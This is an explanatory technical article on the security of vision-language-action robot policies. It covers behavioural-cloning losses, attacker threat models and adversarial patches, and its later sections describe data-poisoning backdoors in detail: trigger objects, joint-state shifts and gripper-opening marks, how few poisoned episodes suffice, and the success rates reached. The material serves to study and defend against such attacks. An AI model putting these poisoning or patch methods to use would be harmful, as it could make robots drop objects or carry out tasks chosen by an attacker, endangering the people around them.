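# Security of vision-language-action robot policies trained by behavioural cloning

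## How a robot policy is fitted to demonstrations

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images, a written instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl" and, in most designs, the joint state (the robot's measurements of its joint angles and gripper), and it outputs the robot's next movements. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web, and continue its training on demonstrations. These are recorded episodes in which someone, usually operating the robot by remote control, carries out a task correctly. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 model that wrote robot actions as text tokens. Later, OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, was trained on 970,000 demonstrations, and Physical Intelligence's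 π0 was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data.

The usual training method is behavioural cloning. The network receives the inputs recorded at some moment of a demonstration, and training adjusts its weights to maximise the probability of the action the demonstrator took at that moment. The weights normally stay fixed while the robot is in use, and such a policy is called frozen. One attempt at a task by the policy is called a rollout. In a rollout, unlike in a demonstration, the policy's own actions determine which images come next, and this causes many of the failures of cloned policies.

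### The behavioural-cloning loss

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the loss in a general form. For a dataset of $N$ demonstrations it amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\xi\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T_\xi} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network, the only thing that training changes.
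- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\xi$ one demonstration in it, $T_\xi$ the number of steps in that demonstration and $\ell$ its instruction. Dividing by $N$ makes the loss an average over demonstrations.
- $o_{\le t}$ is everything observed up to step $t$. Each observation $o_t$ consists of the camera images and, where the design uses it, the joint state.
- $a_t$ is the action that the demonstrator took at step $t$.
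- $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)$ is the probability that the policy gives to this action under those inputs (a probability density, if actions are continuous).

The logarithm turns a product of step probabilities into a sum, and the minus sign gives less probable actions a higher loss. A demonstrated action with probability 1 has a loss of 0, one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

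The formula has no term for harm, refusal or an adversary. A movement that would injure a bystander is penalised no more than any other movement missing from the data. Demonstrations pair each instruction with its execution, so the policy has no example of refusing to copy. The loss is averaged only over recorded inputs, so it does not directly constrain what the network does when an attacker's pattern makes the image unlike any demonstration. Li and colleagues infer from the same formula that an attacker can change $\mathcal{D}$ before training, or change the observations and the instruction afterwards.

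### Three action heads

The network's action head represents the probability over movements. The formula does not specify how, and common designs train the action head in three ways.

OpenVLA turns actions into words. As *OpenVLA* (2024) describes, each action has seven dimensions, and the method cuts the range of each dimension into 256 bins of equal width, between the 1st and 99th percentile of the training data. The 256 least-used tokens of the language model's vocabulary become names for the bins. The network then emits seven tokens per action, one after another, and training applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss to those tokens alone. Cross-entropy for one token is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct bin. Since each token depends on the tokens before it, the seven probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole action:

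$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,\ell) = -\sum_{j=1}^{7}\log p_\theta(b_j\mid b_1,\dots,b_{j-1},o_t,\ell)$$

where $b_j$ is the correct bin in dimension $j$. Suppose the network gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. The joint probability is $0.9^7 = 0.48$, and the loss for the step is $-\ln 0.48 = 0.74$. Code that averages over tokens reports 0.105 for the same step. A network that looks 90% sure of every token thus gives the full demonstrated action slightly less than even odds. That sounds worse than it is, because a neighbouring bin often means nearly the same movement. Cross-entropy takes no account of this: it looks only at the probability of the correct bin, wherever the rest has gone.

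A policy can also be fitted by regression, which does not use action tokens. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) presents OpenVLA-OFT, a recipe that makes OpenVLA output all its action values as continuous numbers in a single pass and trains it to minimise the mean absolute difference between these numbers and the demonstrated values. This amounts to maximum likelihood if one assumes that demonstrations scatter around the prediction in a Laplace distribution of fixed width (for squared error, a Gaussian). The network does not estimate that width, so it outputs a movement without a probability.

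A policy that predicts a single action can also go wrong when several distinct actions would be valid, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the best single prediction under squared error is the average of the two, which leads into the obstacle. It is less clear how often this matters. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies that can represent several distinct actions and found that they seldom did so to any significant degree.

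The π0 family uses flow matching, which generates an action by moving random noise towards the demonstrated actions in several steps. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *$\pi_0$*, attach a separate set of 300 million weights, the "action expert", to a vision-language model of three billion. For each training example the procedure takes the demonstrated actions $A$, draws Gaussian noise $z$ of the same size and a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mixes them into $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)z$. The network receives the mixture along with the observation and predicts the direction from noise to demonstration:

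$$\mathcal{L}_{FM}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,\tau,o_t,\ell)-(A-z)\big\rVert^2$$

For a single number with a demonstrated value of 0.4, noise of −1.2 and $\tau$ of 0.25, the mixture is −0.8 and the correct velocity is 1.6. Following that velocity for the remaining 0.75 gives −0.8 + 0.75 × 1.6 = 0.4, the demonstrated value. Many pairs of noise and action produce the same mixture, so the network learns the average of their velocities. Following these averages from fresh noise reproduces the spread of the demonstrated actions. When the robot runs, π0 starts from noise and follows the learned velocities in ten steps of size 0.1.

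The sign of the target needs checking when someone moves a test from one code base to another. Black and colleagues print the target as $z-A$, which is the negative of the velocity along their own path. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which has the same kind of head, uses $A-z$. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, also write $z-A$, which is correct for them because their time runs from the demonstration at 0 to pure noise at 1. Their entry to a household-robot competition builds on π0.5, a successor of π0 that they describe as still widely used for fine-tuning.

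Only the token head trains directly on a likelihood, and that likelihood is for a bin, so the exact value inside the bin is lost. Regression matches a likelihood only under an assumption about scatter that nobody checks. A flow-matching head defines a distribution over actions, but it trains on squared velocity error as a stand-in for the likelihood, and finding the density of a given action takes a further calculation. A tester can therefore get the probability of any chosen action directly from OpenVLA's outputs, while π0 most readily gives samples, which vary with the noise draw even when the inputs are identical. Some newer models mix the methods. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a model in the π0 family that learns discrete action tokens and flow-matched actions together, while preventing the flow-matching gradients from altering the rest of the network.

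### Action chunks and memory

Most recent policies predict an action chunk, which is a sequence of several future actions. The loss has the same form, with the chunk replacing the single action $a_t$. π0 predicts 50 actions at a time. It executes 25 of them before predicting again on robots that take 50 commands a second, and 16 on slower arms that take 20, so the robot moves for at least half a second without using a new image. The original OpenVLA, by contrast, predicts one action at a time.

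The loss above allows the policy to use all past observations, but Kadam and Parsa report that most VLA policies use only the current time step. Long histories take a lot of compute to process, and a policy that receives them can learn to rely on cues that accompany the correct action without causing it, such as the motion already under way. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes OpenVLA's input as one colour image and one instruction, with a history length of one.

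| Policy | Present inputs | Input from the past | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | one image, instruction | none | one action, as seven tokens |
| OpenVLA-OFT | one or more images, instruction, joint state | none | chunk, by regression |
| π0 | two or three images, instruction, joint angles | none | chunk of 50, by flow matching |
| Larchenko and colleagues' π0.5 variant | three images, task code instead of text, joint state | actions already committed from the previous chunk | chunk of 30, by flow matching |
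| MemER | images, instruction | selected earlier frames, in a high-level planner | subtasks for a lower-level policy |
| Diffusion Policy (not a VLA) | images, joint state | the previous observation | chunk, by denoising |

For the policies without memory, an altered image stops affecting the network directly once a clean image replaces it, but its effects on the scene remain. If the altered image caused the arm to knock over a cup, the cup will still be lying there in the next frame.

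### Why small errors compound

A policy's mistakes tend to lead to more mistakes, because each one leaves the arm slightly out of place and the camera then shows a view that no demonstration contains. If a policy errs on 1% of the demonstrators' observations, it will therefore make more than one mistake on average in a 100-step task, whereas it would average one if mistakes did not affect later steps. An attacker can start the same process deliberately by forcing a few wrong actions.

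Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic worst case. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let $J$ be the expected total cost of a rollout and let $\pi^*$ be the demonstrator. A policy with error rate $\epsilon$ on the demonstrator's observations satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

Roughly, the policy has $T$ chances to leave the demonstrated course, each with probability $\epsilon$, and leaving it can cause mistakes on up to $T$ steps. For the numbers above, the bound is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$ mistakes, which is every step, so it excludes nothing. Actual policies need not do so badly. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem where the error does grow quadratically while $\epsilon$ is small, and putting the same numbers into its formula gives about 29 expected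 mistakes.

Their remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). It trains a policy on demonstrations, runs it, has the expert label each state the policy reached with the right action, adds those labels to the data and trains again. After enough rounds, the extra cost falls to the order of $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u=1$, the example drops from 100 to 1, plus a constant that does not grow with $T$. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because $\epsilon$ now measures errors in the states that the learned policies reach, where 0.01 is harder to achieve. The improvement also depends on the expert being able to undo mistakes. If the robot drops a glass, $u$ may be as large as the number of steps left, which makes the bound quadratic again. Even so, corrective data is part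 of current practice. Kadam and Parsa describe how the training of π*0.6 combines demonstrations with the robot's own attempts and expert interventions.

More recent theory suggests that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic in some settings and too optimistic in others. For discrete actions it looks too pessimistic. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss and a deterministic expert, and derives a bound that does not explicitly include the length of the task. With $n$ demonstrations and a finite set of candidate policies $\Pi$ that includes the expert's, the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and the expert's distributions over whole rollouts is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, with probability $1-\delta$.

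That argument needs the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is possible when actions are sorted into bins but practically impossible when they are real numbers. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. The result covers smooth, deterministic policies without memory, which are close to a regression head that predicts one action at a time. Action chunks, diffusion-style heads or more widely spread demonstrations can avoid this exponential growth. In unstable systems, however, no method that learns from ordinary expert data alone can avoid it in the worst case.

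Researchers only partly understand why chunks help. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that executing long enough chunks without feedback prevents exponential growth of errors if the robot and its low-level controller are stable on their own. The guarantee does not cover policies that predict a chunk but replan after every action. For unstable systems, they propose adding noise to the expert's movements during some recordings and storing the noise-free actions as training targets.

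However, the stability condition often seems to fail. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small action errors at individual states of twelve manipulation tasks and found few states where the error clearly shrank, whether the robot replayed the rest of the chunk or replanned. Chunking can still help. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, found that even with an endless supply of fresh demonstrations, policies that predict one action at a time failed almost completely on two simulated tasks where chunks of 25 actions worked. Lazzati and colleagues offer a different explanation for the benefit. On 90 simulated tasks, a policy that chose each action from an observation several steps old did as well as chunking or better, apparently because human demonstrators react with a delay. In other settings, they found that chunking also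 helps because the policy learns to predict an action from observations of many different ages, and so behaves like an ensemble of models.

### LIBERO and the success rate

Those 90 tasks come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 130 tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. Each task has 50 successful human demonstrations. Most security studies use four suites of ten tasks: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The tasks in Long have several stages. Policies are scored by success rate, the share of rollouts in which they complete the task. Kadam and Parsa report that OpenVLA averages 76.5% and that the OpenVLA-OFT recipe raises this to 97.1%.

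The training loss cannot replace measuring the success rate. Park and Levine followed policies whose loss on held-out demonstrations kept worsening while their success rate generally held or rose. At the point of lowest held-out loss, the success rate was well below its final level. Checking whether a changed dataset or input has damaged a policy therefore requires rollouts. The success rate counts only completion, so an arm that sweeps a glass off the table while moving a carrot to a bowl still scores a success if the carrot arrives. A high score also applies only to the scenes tested. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some policies with near-perfect benchmark results fail after small changes to the scene, with no attacker involved.

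## Listing what an attacker can and cannot change

A threat model is a written statement of what an attacker wants, what they can change, what they know and when they act. It should also list what they cannot do. For a robot policy, these details vary a lot between attackers. A visitor to a kitchen can put a sticker on a cupboard but cannot edit the network's weights. A contributor to a public dataset can add malicious demonstrations without seeing the robot.

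The US standards institute's general taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) separates an attacker's capabilities from their knowledge. Robot policies need the same distinction because anyone can read the weights of an open policy such as OpenVLA, but this does not let them alter the copy on somebody else's robot.

### The places of attack

| Place | What the attacker changes | Who could reach it | Access needed |
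|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | recorded images, actions or instructions | data contributors, robot operators, annotators, dataset hosts | write access to part of the data |
| Training | training code, libraries, the pretrained model | software and model suppliers, a firm hired to train | write access to the code or starting weights |
| Stored weights | the weight file, or the statistics that scale its actions | publishers of downloads, administrators, intruders | write access to the file or memory |
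| Camera image | objects and patterns in view, or the pixels themselves | visitors and suppliers of objects; for pixels, intruders | presence in the scene; for pixels, access to the robot's system |
| Instruction | text or speech | users, bystanders, programs that write instructions | permission to submit an instruction |
| Joint state | measured joint angles and gripper position | intruders, maintenance staff | access to sensors or internal messages |
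| History | earlier frames, actions or notes that the policy reads again | indirectly, anyone who misled an earlier step | influence on earlier inputs, or write access to the memory |
| Serving software | the programs and messages linking robot and policy | anyone who can reach the server | a network connection plus a flaw or stolen password |
| Controller | motion limits, or commands sent after the policy | intruders, maintenance staff | access to the control computer |

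When a policy is trained on public data, more people could tamper with it before the robot starts work. Li and colleagues describe Open X-Embodiment, the collection behind OpenVLA, as about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions. Someone who contributes whole episodes controls the images, the instruction and the actions, whereas an annotator may control only the instruction. NIST treats control over labels separately, and for a cloned policy the label is the demonstrated action. A threat model for data poisoning (changing demonstrations to change the policy) should therefore state whether the attacker can alter the actions or only the accompanying images and instruction.

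A policy can also inherit a backdoor from the model it was built on. A backdoor is behaviour hidden in the weights that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) gives the example of a language model in which an innocuous phrase switches off safety-related behaviour, and a robot policy built on it that reacts to the same phrase. Robot developers often know little about the data used to train the models they adopt. NIST points out that a backdoor attacker usually needs control both during training, to plant the trigger, and later, to present it. The threat model for a backdoor attack therefore needs two entries from the table, such as demonstrations and camera image.

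Printed signs need separate treatment from other run-time changes to the image. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a pattern that corrupts what the network perceives from a sign that the network reads correctly and then obeys. Making the vision more robust does not help against the sign, because the fault is that the network treats words in the scene as commands.

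Liu and colleagues classify each attack by the first place the attacker directly changes. A sticker may cause a wrong action, which moves the arm and so changes the joint state, but it still counts as an attack on the camera image. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers, similarly assigns each risk to the layer where it enters. Classifying attacks this way helps defenders identify the earliest point where a check could have stopped each one.

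Research covers these places unevenly. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 29 concern cameras and other sensors, four concern the robot's internal state, which includes joint readings, and two concern context and memory. They warn that such counts measure research attention, not risk, so the lack of published joint-state attacks is no reason to leave that input off the list.

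The list should include the serving software, because many policies are too large to run on the robot, which instead sends images to a server and receives actions back. An entry in NIST's database of software flaws, *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), concerns LeRobot, an open-source library for robot learning. In versions up to 0.5.1, anyone who could reach the policy server or the robot's client program over the network could run their own code there without logging in, and so would not need to fool the policy.

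### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output. Under NIST's definition, this attacker also knows the training data and any defences, because white-box tests are meant to represent the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. A grey-box attacker has some level of knowledge in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Liu and colleagues add a system-level attacker, who can reach network links, passwords or messages inside the robot.

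Black-box attackers can differ in which model outputs they see. The black-box attacker in *When Alignment Fails* (2025) sees scores as well as actions, while the one in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) sees only the predicted action sequence. This difference would matter on OpenVLA. An attacker who sees the probabilities of the 256 bins can tell that a small change to the image has made another bin slightly more likely, and can build on that change, whereas one who sees only the chosen action learns nothing until that action changes. A person watching the arm from across the room does not even get exact numbers for the action.

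An attack described as model-agnostic may still need access to part of the model. One example is EDPA, a patch attack discussed in *Physical AI*, which needs the internal representations of the policy's image encoder. According to Li and colleagues, most VLA policies inherit a pretrained encoder and typically freeze it or fine-tune it only lightly. If the original encoder is public, an attacker may therefore have a close copy of the policy's encoder even when the rest of the policy is secret.

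How much of the rollout the attacker sees also matters. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) criticises earlier patch work for assuming that the attacker sees entire rollouts, and limits its own attacker to seeing the opening part. This narrower assumption better describes a visitor who watches the robot begin a task.

### What freezing fixes

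While a policy is frozen, an attacker who controls only its inputs cannot change the function it learned in training. The attacker can influence the policy's actions only through the inputs to that function.

The action head may limit these outputs further, and OpenVLA's bins do so. As PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, documents for a decoder of this type, each token becomes the centre $x$ of a bin on a scale from −1 to 1. The code then rescales it with the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions, $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$:

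$$a = q_{01} + \frac{x+1}{2}\,(q_{99}-q_{01})$$

Suppose these percentiles are −0.8 and 0.8 for forward motion. The centre of the highest of the 256 bins is at $x = 0.996$, which gives an action of 0.797. No image or instruction can make the policy output a larger action. The policy also cannot reproduce its demonstrators' most extreme movements, because those lie outside the percentiles.

In robosuite, the simulation framework underneath LIBERO, a controller then clips each action to an allowed input range and rescales it. One example configuration maps inputs from −1 to 1 onto position changes of at most 5 cm, so the action of 0.797 becomes a step of about 4 cm.

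These limits constrain the size of a single command but are a poor guide to how much harm an attacker can do. Twenty-five steps of 4 cm in the same direction move the arm's target by a metre. Opening the gripper is always permitted, and one such command is enough to drop a glass. Seven dimensions of 256 bins each give about $7\times10^{16}$ possible actions, and nobody knows in advance which of them an attacker can make the policy produce in a given scene.

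The guarantee also depends on code outside the network. Regression and flow-matching heads output unbounded real numbers, so their limits come from clipping or from the controller. For OpenVLA, a tester should check how the decoder handles a token that does not correspond to a bin. The percentiles need protection because doubling both would double every movement, up to the controller's limit, without changing the weights.

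Freezing the policy's weights gives no protection against an attacker who can write to the system. Such an attacker can change the policy by flipping bits in the memory that holds the weights, or run code on the robot's computer that sends commands the policy never produced. The weights also change when the owner retrains the policy. If that training uses the robot's own rollouts, as π*0.6's does, recordings of attacked rollouts can become training data.

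### What freezing gives the attacker

A frozen policy does not learn from attacks, so an input that worked once can work again. With deterministic decoding, the same inputs give the same action. A π0-style policy draws fresh noise each time, so the same inputs can give different actions, but the attacker can repeat the attempt. An attack that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

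A real robot's input is rarely quite the same twice because the lighting, camera view and objects vary. To account for this, *Hidden in Plain Sight* optimises a single patch over many different observations so that it also works in new scenes and tasks.

If a policy's weights are open, an attacker can download it, run it in simulation and discard thousands of failed attempts, none of which appear in the owner's logs or count towards a query limit. If the owner has fine-tuned the policy privately, the attacker is testing on a related model, and the attack may not transfer. A threat model should therefore specify exactly which copy the attacker has, and set separate limits on attempts against that copy and against the real robot.

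At run time an attacker usually cannot write the policy's history directly, but they can influence what goes into it. Some policies, such as the π0.5 variant of Larchenko and colleagues, take their own earlier actions as input. If a sticker corrupts one chunk of actions and then disappears, the remaining actions of that chunk still enter the next prediction. Liu and colleagues expect the problem to grow with long-term memory, because a robot might retrieve a false entry as "experience" in many later tasks.

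### How close an attacker has to come

An attacker who wants a particular outcome has to steer a whole rollout, and small misses along the way can add up. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, bound how much they add up. In their threat model, the attacker submits one slightly altered (for example, misspelt) instruction before the rollout, and the frozen policy uses it at every replanning step.

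They compare the attacked rollout with a reference rollout that starts from the same state and reaches the attacker's goal.

- $s_k$ is the state of robot and scene at replanning step $k$ of the attacked rollout, and $s_k^\star$ the state at that step of the reference rollout.
- $u(s)$ stands for the actions that the attacked policy executes in state $s$, and $u^\star(s)$ for those of the reference controller.
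- $\delta_k=\lVert s_k-s_k^\star\rVert$ is the deviation between the two rollouts.
- $\epsilon_k=\lVert u(s_k)-u^\star(s_k)\rVert$ is the mismatch between their actions, measured in the state that the attacked rollout has actually reached.

The proof assumes that nothing reacts too abruptly. A change in the current state alters the next state by at most $L_s$ times as much, and a change in the actions by at most $L_u$ times as much. The reference controller's actions change by at most $L_\star$ times the change in state. One step then gives

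$$\delta_{k+1}\le L_s\delta_k+L_u\lVert u(s_k)-u^\star(s_k^\star)\rVert$$

Adding and subtracting $u^\star(s_k)$ inside the last term splits it into the mismatch $\epsilon_k$ and a remainder of at most $L_\star\delta_k$. With $\alpha=L_s+L_uL_\star$, this becomes

$$\delta_{k+1}\le\alpha\,\delta_k+L_u\epsilon_k$$

Both rollouts start from the same state, so $\delta_0=0$. It follows that $\delta_1\le L_u\epsilon_0$ and $\delta_2\le L_u(\alpha\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1)$, and after $K$ steps

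$$\delta_K\le L_u\left(\alpha^{K-1}\epsilon_0+\alpha^{K-2}\epsilon_1+\dots+\alpha\,\epsilon_{K-2}+\epsilon_{K-1}\right)$$

The result depends heavily on $\alpha$ for 50 steps with $L_u=1$ and a mismatch of 0.5 cm at every step. The last column assumes the attacker's goal allows the object to end up within 8 cm of the reference position.

| α | Bound on final deviation | Part due to the first step | Largest mismatch per step that guarantees the goal |
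|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 cm | 0.003 cm | 0.80 cm |
| 1 | 25 cm | 0.5 cm | 0.16 cm |
| 1.05 | 105 cm | 5.5 cm | 0.04 cm |

Because the deviation is measured from the attacker's desired rollout, a small bound favours the attacker. At α = 0.9, the attacker can miss by half a centimetre at every step and still be certain of the outcome. With a large bound, the attack may still work, but the formula no longer guarantees it. Puthumanaillam and colleagues count an attack only if the original task also fails, which needs a second margin of the same kind.

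The bound can be very loose when the reference controller corrects errors. Suppose an arm's next position is its current position plus the action, and the controller removes a tenth of any displacement at each step. Each step then multiplies existing errors by 0.9, and the deviation in the example stays below 5 cm. With $L_s=1$, $L_u=1$ and $L_\star=0.1$, however, the formula uses α = 1.1 and gives 582 cm, because it adds the size of the correction to the existing displacement instead of subtracting it.

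Contact is also a problem. A gripper that closes a few millimetres to the side may miss a cup entirely, and no moderate constant can relate such a small change in position to such a large change in outcome. Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore claim the bound only for regions where the motion changes smoothly.

The algebra does not require the reference to reach the attacker's goal, so a defender can use the policy with clean inputs as the reference. The same sum then limits how far an attack can push the robot off its normal course. To calculate this limit, the defender would need to know the mismatch in the states that attacked rollouts reach, which tests on recorded images from clean demonstrations do not measure.

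### From the list to a test

A threat model for one test can be short, as in the following example for a robot that should put a bowl on the stove. The numbers are illustrative.

- **Goal:** the bowl ends up on the plate instead.
- **Change:** one printed patch covering at most 5% of the camera image, fixed throughout the rollout.
- **Knowledge:** the public base weights and the defence in use, but not the owner's fine-tuned weights.
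- **Attempts:** any number in simulation and ten on the real robot.
- **Timing:** the attacker places the patch before the rollout and does not know the exact object positions.
- **Excluded:** changes to demonstrations, weights, instruction, joint state, software and controller.

The claim "the policy resists camera attacks" is too vague to be useful, because a tester could support it by showing the robot a few random stickers. NIST notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences tested against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks later broke them.

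An attack that does nothing can look effective if the attacker's goal is undefined. OpenVLA fails 23.5% of its LIBERO rollouts with no attacker present, so if every failed rollout counts as a success for the attacker, a blank sheet of paper with no effect on the policy would have a 23.5% success rate.

Limits on how much an attacker can change an input matter just as much. An attacker who can type any instruction can ask the robot to put the bowl on the plate, and a policy that obeys is working as designed. Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore allow at most 12 character edits and forbid any mention of the attacker's target. These limits are realistic if a person or a filter checks the instruction before it reaches the policy. Without that check, training the policy to resist misspelt instructions adds little security, because the attacker can ask for the target action directly.

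A good security result covers only the kinds of attack that were tested. *BadWAM* (2026) studies attacks on policies that also predict how the scene will develop. In one setting, the attacker sees only the policy's output actions. The paper excludes poisoning, prompt injection and physical changes to the robot's surroundings, so a policy that passed its test could still fail when somebody puts a sticker on the table.

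## Checking the demonstrations for poisoned data

An attacker who can add episodes to a training set needs only a few. Researchers have planted working backdoors in robot policies using one to ten poisoned episodes. So few can be enough because of the behavioural-cloning loss.

### Why five episodes in 500 can suffice

Take one input $x$ and let $n(x,a)$ be the number of times the data pair it with action $a$. This input contributes $-\sum_a n(x,a)\log\pi(a\mid x)$ to the loss. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one demonstrated action to another cannot lower the loss, so $n(x,a)/\pi(a\mid x)$ has to be the same for all of them. The best probabilities are therefore the observed frequencies:

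$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{n(x,a)}{\sum_b n(x,b)}$$

A network flexible enough to fit the data exactly will reproduce how often each action follows each input in the demonstrations, even for rare inputs. If a trigger occurs only in poisoned episodes, the network learns how to respond to it from those episodes alone.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, used a training set of 495 clean episodes from LIBERO-Spatial and five in which an extra cup stands on the table. In those five, the robot puts the cup on the plate, although the instruction is still to put the bowl there. Suppose, for simplicity, that each episode contains a single decision between bowl and cup.

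If the network's output does not depend on whether the cup is present, the loss is lowest when the network assigns a probability of 99% to the bowl and 1% to the cup. The total loss is then 495 × 0.01 + 5 × 4.61 = 28.0, of which the five poisoned episodes contribute 23.0. If the output does depend on the cup's presence, the network can predict the bowl in all 495 episodes without the cup and the cup in all 5 episodes with it, and the loss falls to zero. After adding 10,000 clean episodes without the cup, the robot would still choose the cup in 5 out of 5 episodes that contain it. Adding 45 clean episodes in which the robot ignores the same cup would reduce this to 5 out of 50, or 10%. An attacker will therefore prefer a trigger that never appears in clean data.

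The other action heads lead to the same result. Training on mean absolute error, as OpenVLA-OFT does, fits the median action for each input. Five episodes in 500 have no effect on the median as long as the policy's output does not depend on the cup, but once it does, those five episodes alone determine the median action for inputs that show the cup.

### Why low rates are still hard

A real network cannot treat every input separately, because all inputs share the same weights. Five episodes also show the trigger in only a few places. Huang and colleagues took their episodes from five of the suite's ten tasks, so the policy had to generalise from different layouts in the other five tasks.

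The clean data also interfere with learning from the poisoned examples. If 1% of the examples are poisoned and training draws random batches of eight, 92% of the batches contain no poisoned examples, and those updates train the policy only on the clean tasks. Huang and colleagues compared the gradients of clean and poisoned examples under ordinary training and found that they conflicted 68% of the time, meaning that a step that improved one made the other worse.

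With 1% of the data poisoned, ordinary training gave the attacker little control. Huang and colleagues adapted two earlier attacks, GoBA and BackdoorVLA, to OpenVLA-OFT and found that the robot completed the attacker's task in 7.6% of triggered rollouts with GoBA and 14.8% with BackdoorVLA. The robot almost always approached the trigger object but usually failed later. With GoBA, half of all rollouts failed between lifting the object and releasing it. Both attacks were still harmful, because the policies failed the instructed task in 93.6% and 87.4% of triggered rollouts, compared with 5.6% for an unpoisoned policy with the same object in view.

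Huang and colleagues' method reaches 86.4% target success, and 95.2% success on the normal task without the trigger. It first freezes the policy and uses gradients to adjust the trigger object's surface pattern, size and position, so that the policy attends to the object and predicts actions closer to the attacker's. It then trains two small sets of additional weights, one on clean and one on poisoned episodes, corrects updates that would harm the clean tasks, and merges everything into a single policy.

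This attacker needs the policy's weights and control of the training run, so the 86.4% applies more to a malicious model supplier than to a malicious data contributor. A contributor could still optimise a trigger on public weights and submit episodes containing it. Target success was 68.8% with the optimised trigger and only one shared set of additional weights, and 20.4% with the original trigger and the full training method. The choice of trigger therefore mattered more than the training method, but it is unclear how much of the 68.8% would remain if an owner used their own training settings.

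The attack also worked on a real arm running π0.5, trained with two poisoned and 200 clean demonstrations per task. The robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered trials. It failed the instructed task in 72 of those trials, compared with 32 of 80 without the trigger.

### Failure, a single action or a chosen task

Attack success can refer to very different robot behaviours. *TMT* (2026) illustrates this on a LIBERO task in which the robot should put two groceries in a basket. With BadVLA, a backdoor planted by an attacker who runs the training as a service, the arm moves away from the groceries. With DropVLA, the gripper opens during the task. With GoBA, the robot picks up a different object and carries it off.

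An attacker needs the least control to cause general failure. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, fine-tuned smolVLA, a small open policy, to place a toy brick with a real arm. Their poisoned episodes put a made-up word before the instruction and replace every action with the same fixed pose. Adding three such episodes to 320 clean ones reduced success to zero in 90 rollouts with the word, while success without it stayed at about 50%. With only one poisoned episode, success with the word was 6.7%, but the word alone had already reduced the unpoisoned policy's success to 27.8%. The policy trained with one poisoned episode still predicted the recorded joint angles about as accurately as before, so a test on recordings would not have revealed the damage.

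*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's starting posture as the trigger, through a slight shift in the initial joint state that a maintenance technician could set before a task. A genetic search on a substitute model finds a shift that is small but still effective. The poisoned episodes pair this shift with the normal actions reversed in sign. Reversed actions worked better than random ones, which gave only 68–76% attack success with smolVLA and damaged normal performance, probably because random actions have no consistent pattern to learn. With 10 of the 100 episodes per task poisoned, five policies failed in roughly 90% or more of triggered trials on a real arm, and success without the trigger usually fell by a few percentage points.

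Two details make these results harder to interpret. The original OpenVLA does not receive the joint state, so the trigger must have worked through the camera's view of the arm or through an input added for the experiment. On LIBERO's Long suite, the ACT policy failed 45.7% of triggered rollouts but 51.7% of normal ones, which suggests that the trigger had no effect there.

In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) target a single action, opening the gripper while the robot carries something. They add a small mark to the images of a few episodes and reverse the gripper command for at least eight consecutive steps, the length of an action chunk. Changing only single steps would give overlapping chunks contradictory labels for the same moment. Poisoning 0.31% of 432 episodes, or about one episode, made the gripper open within 0.05 simulated seconds in 98.7% of triggered rollouts, and the success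 rate without the trigger barely changed.

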